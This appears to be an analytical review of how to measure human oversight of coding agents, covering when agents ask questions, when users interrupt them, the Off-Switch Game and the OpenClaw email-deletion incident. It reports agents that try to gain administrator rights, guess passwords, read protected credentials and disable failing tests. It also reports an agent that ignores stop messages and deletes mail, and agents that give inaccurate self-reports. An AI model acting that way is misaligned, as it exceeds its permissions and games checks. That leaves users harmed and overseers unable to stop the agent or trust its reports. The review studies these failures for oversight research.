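All four models did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. The two GPT models asked few questions and missed most of the gaps, although more than half of their questions were useful. Gemini found many more gaps in the database tasks, but nearly two-thirds of its questions there didn't address a gap. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models find gaps harder to spot in software tasks because they know so much about common engineering practice that they fill in a sensible default without noticing that anything is missing.

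They also report that in 45% of one class of Claude's failures, its reasoning showed that it knew it was stuck, but it submitted an answer anyway. This figure comes from 20 failures on database tasks, in runs where Claude had no ask_human tool. With the tool, the figure was 40%, again out of 20. So Claude sometimes recognised a problem and still didn't ask, but the samples are too small to show how often.

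The benchmark tests only part of calibrated deference. Its gaps are nearly impossible to guess, so p is close to 100%. A wrong guess fails the whole task, and a well-aimed question nearly always gets the right answer. Asking about a gap is therefore always correct, and the results can't show whether an agent would sensibly ignore a 4% risk. Every task also has at least three gaps, so an agent that always assumes something is missing is always right.

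### What the leaderboard measures

Newer models score far higher. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the public leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00.

The leaderboard's unlabeled scores match Pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts, rather than Ask-F1. GPT-5.4 scores 9.67 on the leaderboard, while in the paper its Pass@3 over both kinds of task is 9% and its Ask-F1 is 34%. GPT-5.3-Codex scores 4.33 on the leaderboard, while in the paper its Pass@3 is 4% and its Ask-F1 is 28%. The leaders' scores are therefore best compared with the "solved when it had to ask" column above.

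Even that comparison may exaggerate the progress. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24% of all tasks in the paper but scores 38.33 on the leaderboard, and several other older models also gained more than 10 points. Scale Labs doesn't explain the change. Comparing scores within the leaderboard is safer, and there Claude Fable 5.2 solves about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, so the leading models must have become much better at finding out what they are missing. It is less clear whether they have also stopped asking unnecessary questions, because Pass@3 doesn't penalise such questions. An agent that asked 50 questions per task could score as well as one that asked four. The scores are also consistent with a count over all 300 tasks, including 200 public ones that some developers may have trained on.

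### Choosing questions that change the program

It is hard to ask fewer needless questions without missing important ones, because an agent can nearly always think of something else to check. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) addresses this by testing whether the answer to a question would change the code.

CONTRA has a language model list as many questions about a request as it can, with two plausible answers to each. It discards questions that have nothing to do with the program's behaviour or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, two or more programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ. Requiring agreement within each group makes it less likely that a bug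 in one program will look like a real difference. The agent then asks up to five of the surviving questions, and after each answer it drops any that the user has settled.

Fang and colleagues tested this method on 419 requests with known gaps and 80 complete requests, where any question counts as a mistake. They compared it with three simpler methods. In direct prompting, the model decides for itself whether to ask. Ask-or-Assume adds a second agent that checks whether to ask. ClarifyGPT generates questions when several programs written from the same request behave differently. The table shows averages over four models.

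| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA is better on both measures, which is unusual, since ClarifyGPT finds more of the gaps than direct prompting only by asking many more needless questions. But CONTRA still fails to ask over 60% of the questions it should. Its last step, in which the agent chooses questions in light of earlier answers, matters more than running the programs. In a test with GPT-5-mini, removing the last step lowered F1 from 35.4% to 26.7%, while removing the step that runs the programs lowered it to 32.6%.

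A difference in output is an imperfect sign that the user will care. The question to Ines about which of two mail services to use might fail CONTRA's test because the same email arrives either way, even though the services could differ in price and in how they handle customers' addresses. A question about a trivial formatting choice would pass. The method estimates whether an answer changes the program's output, but leaves out L, the harm from getting the answer wrong.

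### Agents that carry on regardless

An agent can also fail to ask for help when it has good reason to. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowing When to Stop* by giving coding agents repair tasks they could normally attempt and then breaking something in the agents' environment. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that it couldn't write to. By its fifth step, it had seen its edit fail, found that the administrator account owned the folder, and tried and failed to change the permissions. Only a person could restore access. The agent kept trying to write to the folder, tried to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it used up its 80 steps.

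For each type of fault, the researchers specified what an agent had to see before it could conclude that it needed help. A program marked the step where each run reached that point. They collected 19,371 runs across eight models, some with faults that only a person could fix and others with temporary faults that cleared when the agent tried again.

When only a person could fix the fault, the agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls. Continuing had almost no chance of success at that point, so asking for help would have been worthwhile under almost any assumption about its downsides.

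The researchers repeated the runs after giving the agents a tool called escalate_to_human, which ends the run and files a structured request for help. They told the agents to use it for lasting faults that they couldn't fix themselves.

| When only outside help could fix the fault | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls after sufficient evidence (average) | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of sufficient evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
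| Runs that hit the limit on steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The unsafe requests, which included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling tests, all came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Agents without the tool could already end a run honestly by submitting their work as unverified, so the improvement isn't simply due to having a way to stop. The tool may have helped by making clear that handing over was acceptable. But it came with new instructions, and the study can't show how much the tool and the instructions each contributed.

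Giving agents this option also led some to stop too soon. In ten runs, the agent handed over because of a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs used GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Other models rarely used the tool. The smaller of two Qwen3-Coder models filed a request in 19.7% of the runs that needed one. In a separate test on new tasks, a monitor that showed this model the accumulated evidence raised its rate of accepted requests from 16.3% to 42.5%.

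A request for help can also be well timed but hard to use. The model GPT-5.6 Terra judged that 74.1% of the requests gave a person enough information to act on immediately. The rest nearly always fell short because they didn't fully explain what the agent had already done or checked. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own requests the highest marks. The scoring was blind to which model had written each request, but it may still be biased toward GPT-5.6 Terra's own style.

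The tool had almost no effect on how quickly agents found the evidence, which took them 7.51 steps without it and 7.52 with it. This may be the most important result for anyone who counts agents' questions, because a log would contain many more requests for help after the tool was added, even though the agents were no better at diagnosing the problem.

### How instructions and training change asking

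Instructions can have an even larger effect. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products, where agents rarely asked questions under the default settings. They added a second question tool to Codex and told the agent it would fail the task if it didn't ask. The average rose from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per attempt, and the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 7% to 53%. With the same wording, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and solved 12% of tasks. Codex used GPT-5.5 throughout, so how often an agent asks can change ninefold without any change in the underlying model.

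Training can change a model's own tendency to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards over many attempted tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the project, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Training on only one kind of task also improved results on the other, which suggests that the model had learned something general about when to ask. The researchers tested on only 30 new tasks of each kind, so the exact gains are uncertain.

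These rewards implicitly penalize asking. Without the final bonus, a question raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap. In a task with four gaps, the bonus lowers that threshold to about 15%. The researchers chose the values to encourage the model to try out questions, not to reflect how much an interruption burdens a real user. A developer could change the values to make the model ask more or less often, but the result still might not suit users whose work and patience differ.

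Training that rewards only finished tasks can suppress questions altogether. If nobody answers questions during training, q is zero and asking never leads to a reward. Even an agent with a 95% chance of being wrong does better to guess, because one guess in 20 is rewarded. If a simulated user answers every question and asking carries no penalty, c is zero and the agent has no reason to limit its questions. Developers who want calibrated deference therefore need to give the model useful answers in training and apply some penalty for asking.

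Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence they observed to training that rewards completing tasks, and Trinh and colleagues criticize most benchmarks for giving a lucky guess the same score as a careful question. This explanation of persistence is plausible, but neither team tested it by training the same model with and without completion-only rewards. The differences between models also show that such training doesn't always have the same result. For example, neither GPT-5.6 model in the persistence study ever ran out of steps, even without the escalation tool.

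### Why a question rate can't show calibration

In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 asked a similar number of questions in database and software tasks (an average of 4.5 and 4.7 per task), but its questions were more useful in the database tasks. There, 54% of its questions were useful and it resolved 61% of the gaps, compared with 26% and 35% in the software tasks.

A rate per turn also doesn't show whether an agent asks at the right moments. Suppose an agent asks a question in 3 of 100 turns, which is close to Claude Code's rate among the open-source developers in SWE-chat. With the same 3% rate, its precision and recall are both 100% if those were the only three turns that needed a question, and both zero if 20 other turns needed one instead.

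Measuring precision and recall requires a list of the moments when asking would have helped, and ordinary logs don't include one. A reader can roughly estimate precision by checking whether each answer changed what the agent did next. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on questions the agent never asked. Pushback reveals some of those, but only when the user noticed that something was wrong.

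Even with both measures, researchers would still need to know how serious each mistake would have been. Ask-F1 gives every gap the same weight, so an agent that asks about a date format but not about deleting customer records scores the same as one that does the reverse. Researchers could get better evidence by planting gaps of known severity in ordinary work, with the users' consent, and including complete requests to catch needless questions. Anthropic's research vendor did something similar when it planted dangerous commands to test human approval.

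## Do interruptions show that people can still redirect the agent?

When Ines stopped her agent from rewriting the failing tests, she noticed the problem while the agent was still working, the agent stopped when she pressed Esc, and in the next turn it fixed the code as she had asked. An interruption rate counts only the key press or typed correction, not whether the person noticed in time, whether the agent stopped, or whether it then did what the person wanted.

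### When people step in

People in SWE-chat often interrupt when the product has paused to show them something. In 14.7% of interruptions, the agent had just presented a plan, although calls that present a plan make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect the agent before it has changed any code, when little work is lost.

By a rough calculation, users interrupted about a third of the plan presentations, where the agent pauses, compared with roughly one in 200 of the other tool calls. This assumes that 69% of the prompts went to Claude Code and that users interrupted 4.5% of those turns. That gives about 7,100 interruptions, of which about 1,000 came at one of the dataset's 2,966 plan presentations. Anthropic's 39% rejection rate for plans is similar, so in many of these interruptions users were probably just rejecting the plan.

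In most of the other interruptions, the user had to notice something without help. The log records when the user stepped in but not when the agent first went wrong, so it can't show whether the user acted in time.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) measures interventions in more detail, though for agents that use websites, not coding agents. The researchers asked 20 people to do 20 tasks each, such as finding a round trip within a budget, with an agent that worked in their browser. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the person could pause it or take over at any time. The researchers counted each unbroken run of human steps as one intervention. The example in the table is an invented ten-step task in which the person takes steps 4, 9 and 10.

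| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Interventions ÷ all steps | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% |
| Intensity | Human steps ÷ agent steps | 3 ÷ 7 = 43% |
| Position | Average of each human step's number ÷ the task's length | (0.4 + 0.9 + 1.0) ÷ 3 = 0.77 |
| Return of control | Share of interventions after which the agent takes another step | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |

On tasks that the researchers set, people took an average of 1.6 steps and the agent 7.1. On tasks that people chose themselves, the averages were 0.9 and 6.1. Guo and colleagues then sorted the participants into four groups with similar habits:

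- "Takeover" users step in rarely and late, and then tend to finish the task themselves.
- "Hands-on" users step in often, also fairly late, and give control back some of the time.
- "Collaborative" users step in selectively and earlier, and consistently give control back.
- "Hands-off" users let the agent do nearly everything.

In the data used to predict interventions, 11 of 131 steps in the Takeover group were interventions (8%), compared with 37 of 296 in the Hands-on group (12.5%) and none in the Hands-off group. There were only 20 people in four groups, so these rates reflect a few individuals more than users in general.

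The return of control is the most useful of the four measures for this question. A Takeover user and a Collaborative user could have the same interruption rate, but the Takeover user has only shown that they can stop the agent and do the work without it. However, the measure is easy to meet, because one more step by the agent counts as a return of control even if the step is wrong.

Guo and colleagues also tried to make noticing easier by training models to predict when a user would step in. Each of their two fine-tuned models predicted about 8 of the 37 interventions in the test data, and about half of its predictions were correct. Their original agent let users intervene at any step, so they built a version that invited users to intervene only at the moments a model picked. Sixteen people rated the new version 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the original, although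 only four of the sixteen had used both. People seem to like not having to watch, but they lose some control if the model misses most of the moments when they would have stepped in.

People can also notice a problem and decide not to step in. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers watched an agent build web pages step by step in Figma, a design program. The designers could see when it had misunderstood the task, and many wanted to correct it by editing the page themselves. But the agent couldn't distinguish their edits from its own. It sometimes misread or reversed them, and the designers became reluctant to intervene.

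The researchers then built an agent that tracked the user's edits and decided whether each one should change its plan. Twelve designers used it over two days and worked alongside it in 34% of 255 turns. This second study was longer and had different participants, so the better agent may not fully explain why they were willing to join in. Still, the first study shows that a low interruption rate can mean people have learned that interrupting doesn't work.

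### Why an agent would yield

The model cannot block an interruption made with the Esc key, but it may not act on a typed correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses when an agent has a reason to let a person stop it.

In their game, a robot is considering an action. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure whether this action is good for her. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off is worth 0 to her.

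Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. The value of waiting depends on how well the human judges the action.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Waits for a perfect judge | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Waits for a judge who errs a fifth of the time | 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 20 | 4.4 |
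| Waits for a judge who guesses | 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 20 | 0.5 |

A perfect judge blocks the action only when it is bad, so the robot loses nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the robot believes, and that waiting is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the judge makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh the bad actions she would block against the good ones she would block by mistake. In this example, waiting is better as long as she errs less than about 46% of the time.

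A more confident robot has less reason to wait for a human. If the robot's estimated chance of +10 is 95%, acting at once is worth 8.5, and waiting for the judge who errs a fifth of the time is worth only 7.4. This robot should wait only for someone who errs less than about 10% of the time. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be unwise to give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

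Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her information, and the second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. When the robot is very certain, σ² is small, and so is the benefit, however good her judgement is.

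Developers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. The paper concludes that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

On this account, when people stop paying attention, they are less likely to notice a problem and the agent has less reason to yield to them. A judge who never blocked a good action but blocked only 14% of bad ones, about the share Anthropic's testers refused, would raise the value in the first example from 1 to 1.8.

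The robot in the game announces its action and waits, which is closer to an approval request than to an interruption, where a person has to step in while the agent is already working. The model also covers only one decision, and waiting takes no time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the action in another way, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

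Today's coding agents are language models, and how they respond to "stop" depends on their training and the program around them, not on this calculation. The game is more useful as a warning about agents that yield only when they expect the person to be right. A user may want to stop an agent that has good reason to think the user is wrong, so the program has to enforce the stop.

### A stop message that failed

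In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, couldn't stop OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, by telling it to stop. According to Tom's Hardware, she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting. She ordered it to stop twice, in different words, then ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand. Krebs on Security (2026) describes her screenshots of the orders, which she gave by instant message. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that also appears in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026).

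Sources differ on how much Yue lost. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the agent deleted over 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. Both accounts rely on what Yue posted.

Yue blamed the lost instruction on compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the program compresses earlier text to make room. Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and her instruction to wait disappeared during compaction. She called relying on the trial a "rookie mistake".

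Compaction explains why the agent began deleting without permission, but not why it continued after she told it to stop. Her messages may have waited in a queue while it worked, as typed corrections can in Claude Code, or the model may have received them and carried on.

Yue noticed the problem while she could still act, and killing the processes worked. Her attempts to stop the agent from her phone failed because she could send it text but apparently had no way to halt the program. A researcher counting messages that tried to stop or correct the agent would find two interruptions in quick succession, which looks like close supervision.

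Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design those systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. It doesn't set a rate of interruptions, so a provider could comply even if nobody ever needed to press the button. Frequent presses would prove little about people's ability to stop the system if the button sometimes failed. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the article won't apply to most coding agents, but whether people can interrupt the system would be a suitable test for them too.

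Article 14 also requires the system to stop in a safe state, which is harder for an agent than for a system that only gives advice. Pressing Esc doesn't undo finished work, so if Ines's agent had already rewritten four test files badly, she would still have to restore them. Stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records between databases could leave both databases in a worse state than letting it finish.

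### Where the work goes next

An agent that stops or accepts a correction still has to do the right thing next. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind* with a benchmark called InterruptBench. They took 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. A language model split each task into an altered first request and a follow-up message that fixed it. The message supplied a missing detail (an addition), corrected a mistake (a revision) or removed an unnecessary condition (a retraction).

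The researchers first ran each agent on the altered request to count its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the user's message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue from the page it had reached. A program checked whether the result matched what the user finally wanted. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
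|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

The messages clearly helped. Without them, the models met the user's final wishes in 8–13% of the addition tasks, under 5% of the revision tasks, and 13–30% of the retraction tasks. The retraction baseline is higher, probably because a result that meets the retracted condition often meets the looser request too. Most agents that adapted did so within about ten actions of the message.

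Even so, the best model produced the result the user wanted only about half the time. In one failure, the agent accepted a correction without acting on it. The user had asked it to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the trip should start at Randyland, also in Pittsburgh. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. A log of the session would show an interruption, perhaps an acknowledgement, and a finished task, so the user could appear to have redirected the agent successfully.

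Some messages made the result worse. Mistral Large 3 would have met the user's final wishes in 21 of the retraction tasks if the user had said nothing, but it failed 10 of those 21 after receiving the message. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 6 of 50 such tasks. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

Agents were also less likely to succeed when they needed several corrections. In a separate test, Zou and colleagues split each task so that the agent needed three messages. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 42% of the tasks after receiving all three. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 21.2% after the second message and 20.6% after the third, although the third contained information it needed.

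The benchmark's baseline runs never give the agent the complete request at the start, so an agent that fails after a correction might have failed because the task was too hard rather than because of the interruption. All six models also date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. The results are more useful as evidence that people can stop an agent without successfully redirecting it than as an estimate of how often redirection fails today.

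Real coding sessions contain both kinds of failure. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 SWE-chat sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common problems was that the user's interruption ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. In another low-rated session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting even though the user corrected it repeatedly. Each correction counted as human oversight even though none of them worked.

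Working in smaller steps may make redirection easier. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers at Microsoft use a coding agent on 33 open problems in projects they already knew. The developers solved about half. Those who went through a problem piece by piece succeeded more often than those who handed it over whole, as did those who worked with the agent to improve its output. The study is small and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model. Some problems may also have been easier to divide up, which could explain part of the difference.

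The person's knowledge also seems to matter. In Anthropic's June 2026 study of expertise, novices abandoned troubled sessions about three times as often as everyone else (19% versus 5–7%). A session counted as troubled if the transcript contained clear evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user, and as abandoned if it failed and nobody had written any code. Novices reached at least partial success in 60% of troubled sessions, compared with 80–81% for people with intermediate knowledge or better.

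Most of the difference is between novices and everyone else, so a person may need only a working knowledge of the subject, rather than expertise, to get an agent back on course. But these figures don't count interruptions, and some novices may have given up without trying to redirect the agent.

The expertise ratings are also partly circular. Claude rated each person partly on whether they tended to correct it or it tended to correct them. Someone who caught the agent's mistakes was therefore more likely to count as an expert, and catching mistakes is also part of how people recover a session that has gone wrong. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, but this doesn't remove the overlap. A better test would measure people's knowledge beforehand, give them all the same session after the agent had gone wrong, and see who could correct it.

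## Telling a better agent from a less attentive user

Suppose an agent working for a team makes or is about to make 100 errors in one month. It asks about 30 of them in time, and users catch 42 of the other 70 by interrupting, which leaves 28 missed errors. Six months later, the log for a similar month shows 15 questions and 21 interruptions, half as many of each.

One explanation is that the agent has improved and now makes only 50 errors. Another is that it still makes 100, but it asks about fewer of them and the users have stopped watching closely.

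| | Earlier month | Later, with a better agent | Later, with less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Errors the agent asks about | 30 (30%) | 15 (30%) | 15 (15%) |
| Errors users catch, as a share of the rest | 42 (60%) | 21 (60%) | 21 (25%) |
| Missed errors | 28 | 14 | 64 |

The two later months have identical logs, but one has more than four times as many missed errors as the other. Comparing the interruption and question rates doesn't help tell them apart, because all three columns have five questions for every seven interruptions.

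Other cases are possible too. In this example, the later log accounts for 36 errors, so the number missed is the total minus 36. That is fewer than the original 28 only if the total fell below 64, a drop of more than 36%. The log doesn't include the total, so we can't tell from the log alone whether halving both counts was an improvement.

### The hidden quantities

Let E be the number of errors, a the share that the agent asks about in time, and d the share of the rest that users catch by interrupting. Then:

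questions = a × E

interruptions = (1 − a) × d × E

missed errors = (1 − a) × (1 − d) × E

A log gives the first two results, but there are three unknowns (a, d and E). Dividing questions by interruptions gives a ÷ ((1 − a) × d). E cancels out, so the ratio doesn't show how many errors there were.

Real logs have more unknowns, because some questions are needless and some interruptions have nothing to do with an error. If u is the number of needless questions and v the number of unrelated interruptions, then:

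missed errors = E − (questions − u) − (interruptions − v)

In the February study, only 32% of interruptions supplied context or a correction, so v may be large. If users learn not to interrupt just because they are impatient, v and the interruption rate both fall, even though the agent is no better and the users are just as attentive.

A person can also see fewer questions because another agent answers some of them. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a team of agents that rewrote six programs in a safer programming language. The agents raised 125 issues for the user, but a separate agent answered 96 of them on the user's behalf and forwarded only 29. Counting only the questions that reached the user would miss 77% of those the agents raised.

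The formula also counts all errors equally. Fourteen missed errors can do more harm than 64 if one of the fourteen deletes a customer database.

### Fewer interventions among Anthropic's staff

From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's staff fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that staff were giving Claude more autonomy and getting better results with less intervention.

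The success rate measures results, which the invented log did not, and it makes it more likely that the agent had improved. If staff had stopped watching an agent that was no better than before, their hardest tasks should have gone worse. Newer models also came out during those months.

But Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and an error that nobody notices may leave no sign of failure in the session. If staff became less attentive, some sessions that would once have ended in a complaint would now look like successes. This would have to happen very often to double the success rate, so it is probably not the whole explanation. However, Anthropic doesn't publish the two rates, and a rise from 10% to 20% would leave far more failures than a rise from 45% to 90%.

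The two figures also seem to cover different sessions. The success rate is for the hardest of four task categories, while the average number of interventions appears to cover all four. Staff could have watched the hardest tasks as closely as ever and paid less attention to the rest.

Anthropic's post doesn't define an intervention. If approvals count, staff who switched to auto-approve would have lowered the average number of interventions per session without watching any less. Anthropic's earlier study of its staff found 4.1 human turns per transcript in August 2025, fewer than the post's 5.4 interventions per session for the same month. The two studies must have counted different things or sampled different sessions, so the earlier fall from 6.2 to 4.1 and the later one from 5.4 to 3.3 can't form one continuous series.

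Harder tasks are an unlikely cause of the fall, because they usually need more human input. The earlier study found that average task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale between February and August. New employees could have contributed to the fall if they interrupt less, as beginners among the public do. Splitting the same work into more sessions could also have contributed.

Staff may also have been intervening more than they needed to. Anthropic says its findings point to a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, some of the fall comes from v, the interventions that weren't catching errors, and that part didn't require the agent to improve. Anthropic could test this on its own code by checking whether work from sessions with few interventions later needed more repairs.

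### Steady rates in SWE-chat

Baumann and colleagues found that question, interruption and pushback rates stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026, while the share of vibe-coded sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

Agents may have improved about as fast as users gave them more to do, which would keep the number of errors per turn steady. But the rates of interruptions and questions could also have stayed level if errors became more common while agents and users caught a smaller share of them.

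The people in the data changed too. Between the April and September releases, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The question and interruption rates come from Claude Code sessions alone, so the change in products shouldn't affect them much, but the new users might.

An influx of beginners can lower the overall interruption rate even if nobody changes their behaviour. In Anthropic's public data, beginners interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. If experienced users account for 1,000 turns and beginners then add another 1,000, the overall rate falls from about 9% to 7%. Similarly, the overall rate in SWE-chat could stay flat even if existing users were interrupting more often. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so this problem affects any count from those months.

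Permission settings changed throughout the period. By June, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Auto mode became the default for many users in August. People had fewer approval prompts to refuse, so they should have interrupted more often to object. If the interruption rate stayed flat, they may have been objecting less overall.

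In SWE-chat, users committed 44.3% of agent-written code to their projects in the April release and 59.4% in the September one. Users commit more of the agent's code when vibe coding (65.0%, compared with 55.9% when they write some of the code themselves), so the growth of vibe coding explains part of the rise. At those rates, even a complete switch to vibe coding would add only about nine of the 15 points. The rest could come from better code, different users or less careful reading. Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether vibe coders keep more code because it is better or because they scrutinise it less.

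The security results are more direct evidence that the counts can reveal little. Vibe-coded work introduced three to four times as many vulnerabilities per line as other work, although its question, interruption and pushback rates were similar. Neither the agent nor the user caught these vulnerabilities.

The size of that gap is uncertain. A single rule, about how projects refer to outside automation scripts, produced a third of the scanner's findings. The overall rate was 0.13 per 1,000 lines, barely above the 0.12 for code written entirely by humans, so vibe-coded work made up at most about 6% of the added lines, despite making up 41% of sessions. Some of the human commits must therefore be enormous, and if they contain many copied or generated lines, the human rate is misleadingly low. The paper doesn't report monthly vulnerability rates, but anyone could calculate them from the public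 data.

In Tang and colleagues' longer series, which ends in April 2026, visible breakdowns per user turn fell from February 2025 onward. Their fitted line implies a drop of about 12 per 100 turns over the whole period. Command-line agents became more common in the data over that time, and their sessions have about 5 breakdowns per 100 turns, compared with 13 for agents built into code editors. A complete switch from editors to the command line would account for 8 of the 12. The rest could be due to better agents, or to developers who noticed or objected to less.

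Broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports also made up a growing share of breakdowns. False reports are a particular problem for oversight because a user who relies on the agent's summary won't catch an error that the summary hides. But the total number of breakdowns was shrinking, so the growing share doesn't necessarily mean that agents made more false reports per turn.

### Later figures from other developers

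No developer appears to have published a later series for both rates, but several have published figures relevant to task difficulty and how much attention each agent gets.

OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 70.2% of users had made a request that would take a person more than an hour, up from December. By June, the heaviest 1% of daily users at OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of Codex work a day. Over a ten-hour working day, that averages six agents at once. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that more than 60% of Codex users ran several tasks at once at some point in the day, up from less than half in mid-April.

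Heavy users of the code editor Cursor also commonly run several agents at once. According to Cursor, 86.6% of its most engaged group had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. The typical set of code changes that users submitted for review more than doubled in size from the start of January.

People running six agents have less time to watch each one, which probably tends to lower d. This doesn't prove that d fell, because someone can ignore all six while the agents work and then check the results carefully.

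Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* tries to measure human involvement using activity data from companies that use Claude Code. In 83% of the longest turns (the top 0.1%), a person was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. Part of this difference comes from turn length itself, since a minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 90-minute one. A person who reads every step without typing may also look uninvolved. Jellyfish can't distinguish an interruption from a user adding context, so it can't calculate an interruption rate from this data.

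### What a change in both rates could mean

Knowing whether each rate rose or fell narrows down the explanations only slightly, because each combination of rises and falls has at least one harmless explanation and one worrying one.

| Questions | Interruptions | Benign reading | Worrying reading | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | The agent makes fewer errors | The agent guesses more and the user has stopped watching | Errors found in turns that nobody stopped |
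| Rise | Fall | The agent asks before the user has to step in | Needless questions fill the log while the user stops watching | Whether answers change the work, and whether users reject bad suggestions |
| Fall | Rise | The agent settles small matters alone and users steer it instead of approving each step | The agent guesses where it should ask, and users clean up | Whether a question could have prevented the interruptions |
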